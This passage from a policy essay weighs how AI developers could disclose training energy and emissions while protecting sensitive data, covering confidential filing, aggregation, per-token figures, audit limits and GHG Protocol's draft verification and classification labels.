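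A rival could learn more from the energy used in a single training run, because it could run the formula backwards to estimate the computation. If it knew that the invented model had used 41,700 MWh, and assumed a chip speed within the range in the first table, it could put the training computation between 3.75 × 10^25 and 6.25 × 10^25 operations. That would help it judge how much the developer had spent and whether the developer was still scaling up. The rival still couldn't tell a large model trained on less data from a smaller one trained on more, and it would learn nothing about the data itself. Publishing the figure a year later would remove much of its commercial value, since many developers would have replaced their models by then.

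Outsiders can already locate some data centres. The Harvard team confirmed hyperscale data centres from satellite images, and the EU's draft labels would name individual sites. A developer might reasonably object, for security reasons, to revealing which building held an unreleased model. But readers can calculate emissions from the grid region without knowing the address, so the developer could publish its electricity use by region.

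Developers could also gain from disclosure. The white paper cites research on open models in which outside tests overstated inference energy by 4 to 20 times because they missed the savings from serving many customers at once. A provider that published its own measurements could lower the emissions its customers report. This incentive works only for developers that are more efficient than the estimates suggest, so it can't replace a legal requirement.

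### Confidential filing, aggregation and audit

One way a law could protect sensitive data is confidential filing, in which a regulator receives the details and the public does not. The regulator could compare a developer's reported electricity use with its cloud provider's records, which would reveal any computing cluster left out of the report. The regulator would need staff with the right expertise, and customers would still have no figure to use. The EU already requires confidential documentation for models, but its rules don't provide for this comparison.

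Aggregating emissions across the industry does little to hide each company's figure when only a few companies train the largest models. If a regulator published a combined figure for two developers, each could subtract its own emissions to find the other's. A yearly total for each company works better because it hides the figures for individual training runs and still lets readers hold the company accountable for its total.

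The white paper also suggests protecting data on training emissions by publishing only a figure per token. A developer could report 0.1 kg per million tokens without revealing its total emissions or its number of tokens. But 10,000 tonnes over 100 trillion tokens gives the same result as 1,000 tonnes over 10 trillion, so outsiders couldn't check either number, and an auditor would have to see both.

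An auditor can check confidential records without publishing them. For limited assurance, the level California requires from 2027, the auditor mostly asks questions, compares figures and looks for anomalies, then states whether anything suggests a material error. This review should catch a developer that reports half the electricity on its bills. It is less likely to catch one that records experiments as inference, because the electricity total would be the same. To check the split between experiments and inference, an auditor would need to sample the job logs and trace each sampled job to its purpose.

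An audit also can't make up for a weak rule. If the law lets a developer leave out failed runs, an auditor can approve a figure that omits them. The most useful arrangement is therefore for developers to publish a yearly total by grid region and open their records of individual runs to an auditor and the regulator.

### Showing what was measured and verified

Readers also need to know which parts of a total are based on meter readings. The breakdown by data type in GHG Protocol's March 2026 draft would help, and the group revising the Corporate Standard may add a tier for measured emissions. If two developers each reported 900,000 tonnes from rented computing, the breakdown could show that one used its providers' data and the other used its invoices.

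The draft has a large gap, though, because both classification options include an "Unclassified" tier for emissions that companies are unable or unwilling to sort. A developer could put all 900,000 tonnes in that tier, although the second option might not keep it. An AI disclosure law could close the gap by banning the label for computing, which is usually a developer's largest source of emissions.

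The draft also introduces three labels for outside checks: verified, partially verified and not verified. GHG Protocol decided against requiring verification in the draft because of its cost, especially for smaller companies, but the Corporate Standard group will consider a requirement for all three scopes. Under the draft, a company that had none of its Scope 3 emissions checked would not have to say so.

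The label "partially verified" could also mislead readers. A developer with a million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions might have an auditor check 20,000 tonnes from business travel and use the label for the whole inventory. The draft would require the developer to disclose which emissions the auditor had checked, but GHG Protocol hasn't settled the format. For AI developers, the label should appear beside the figure for emissions from computing, with the percentage of that figure the auditor checked.
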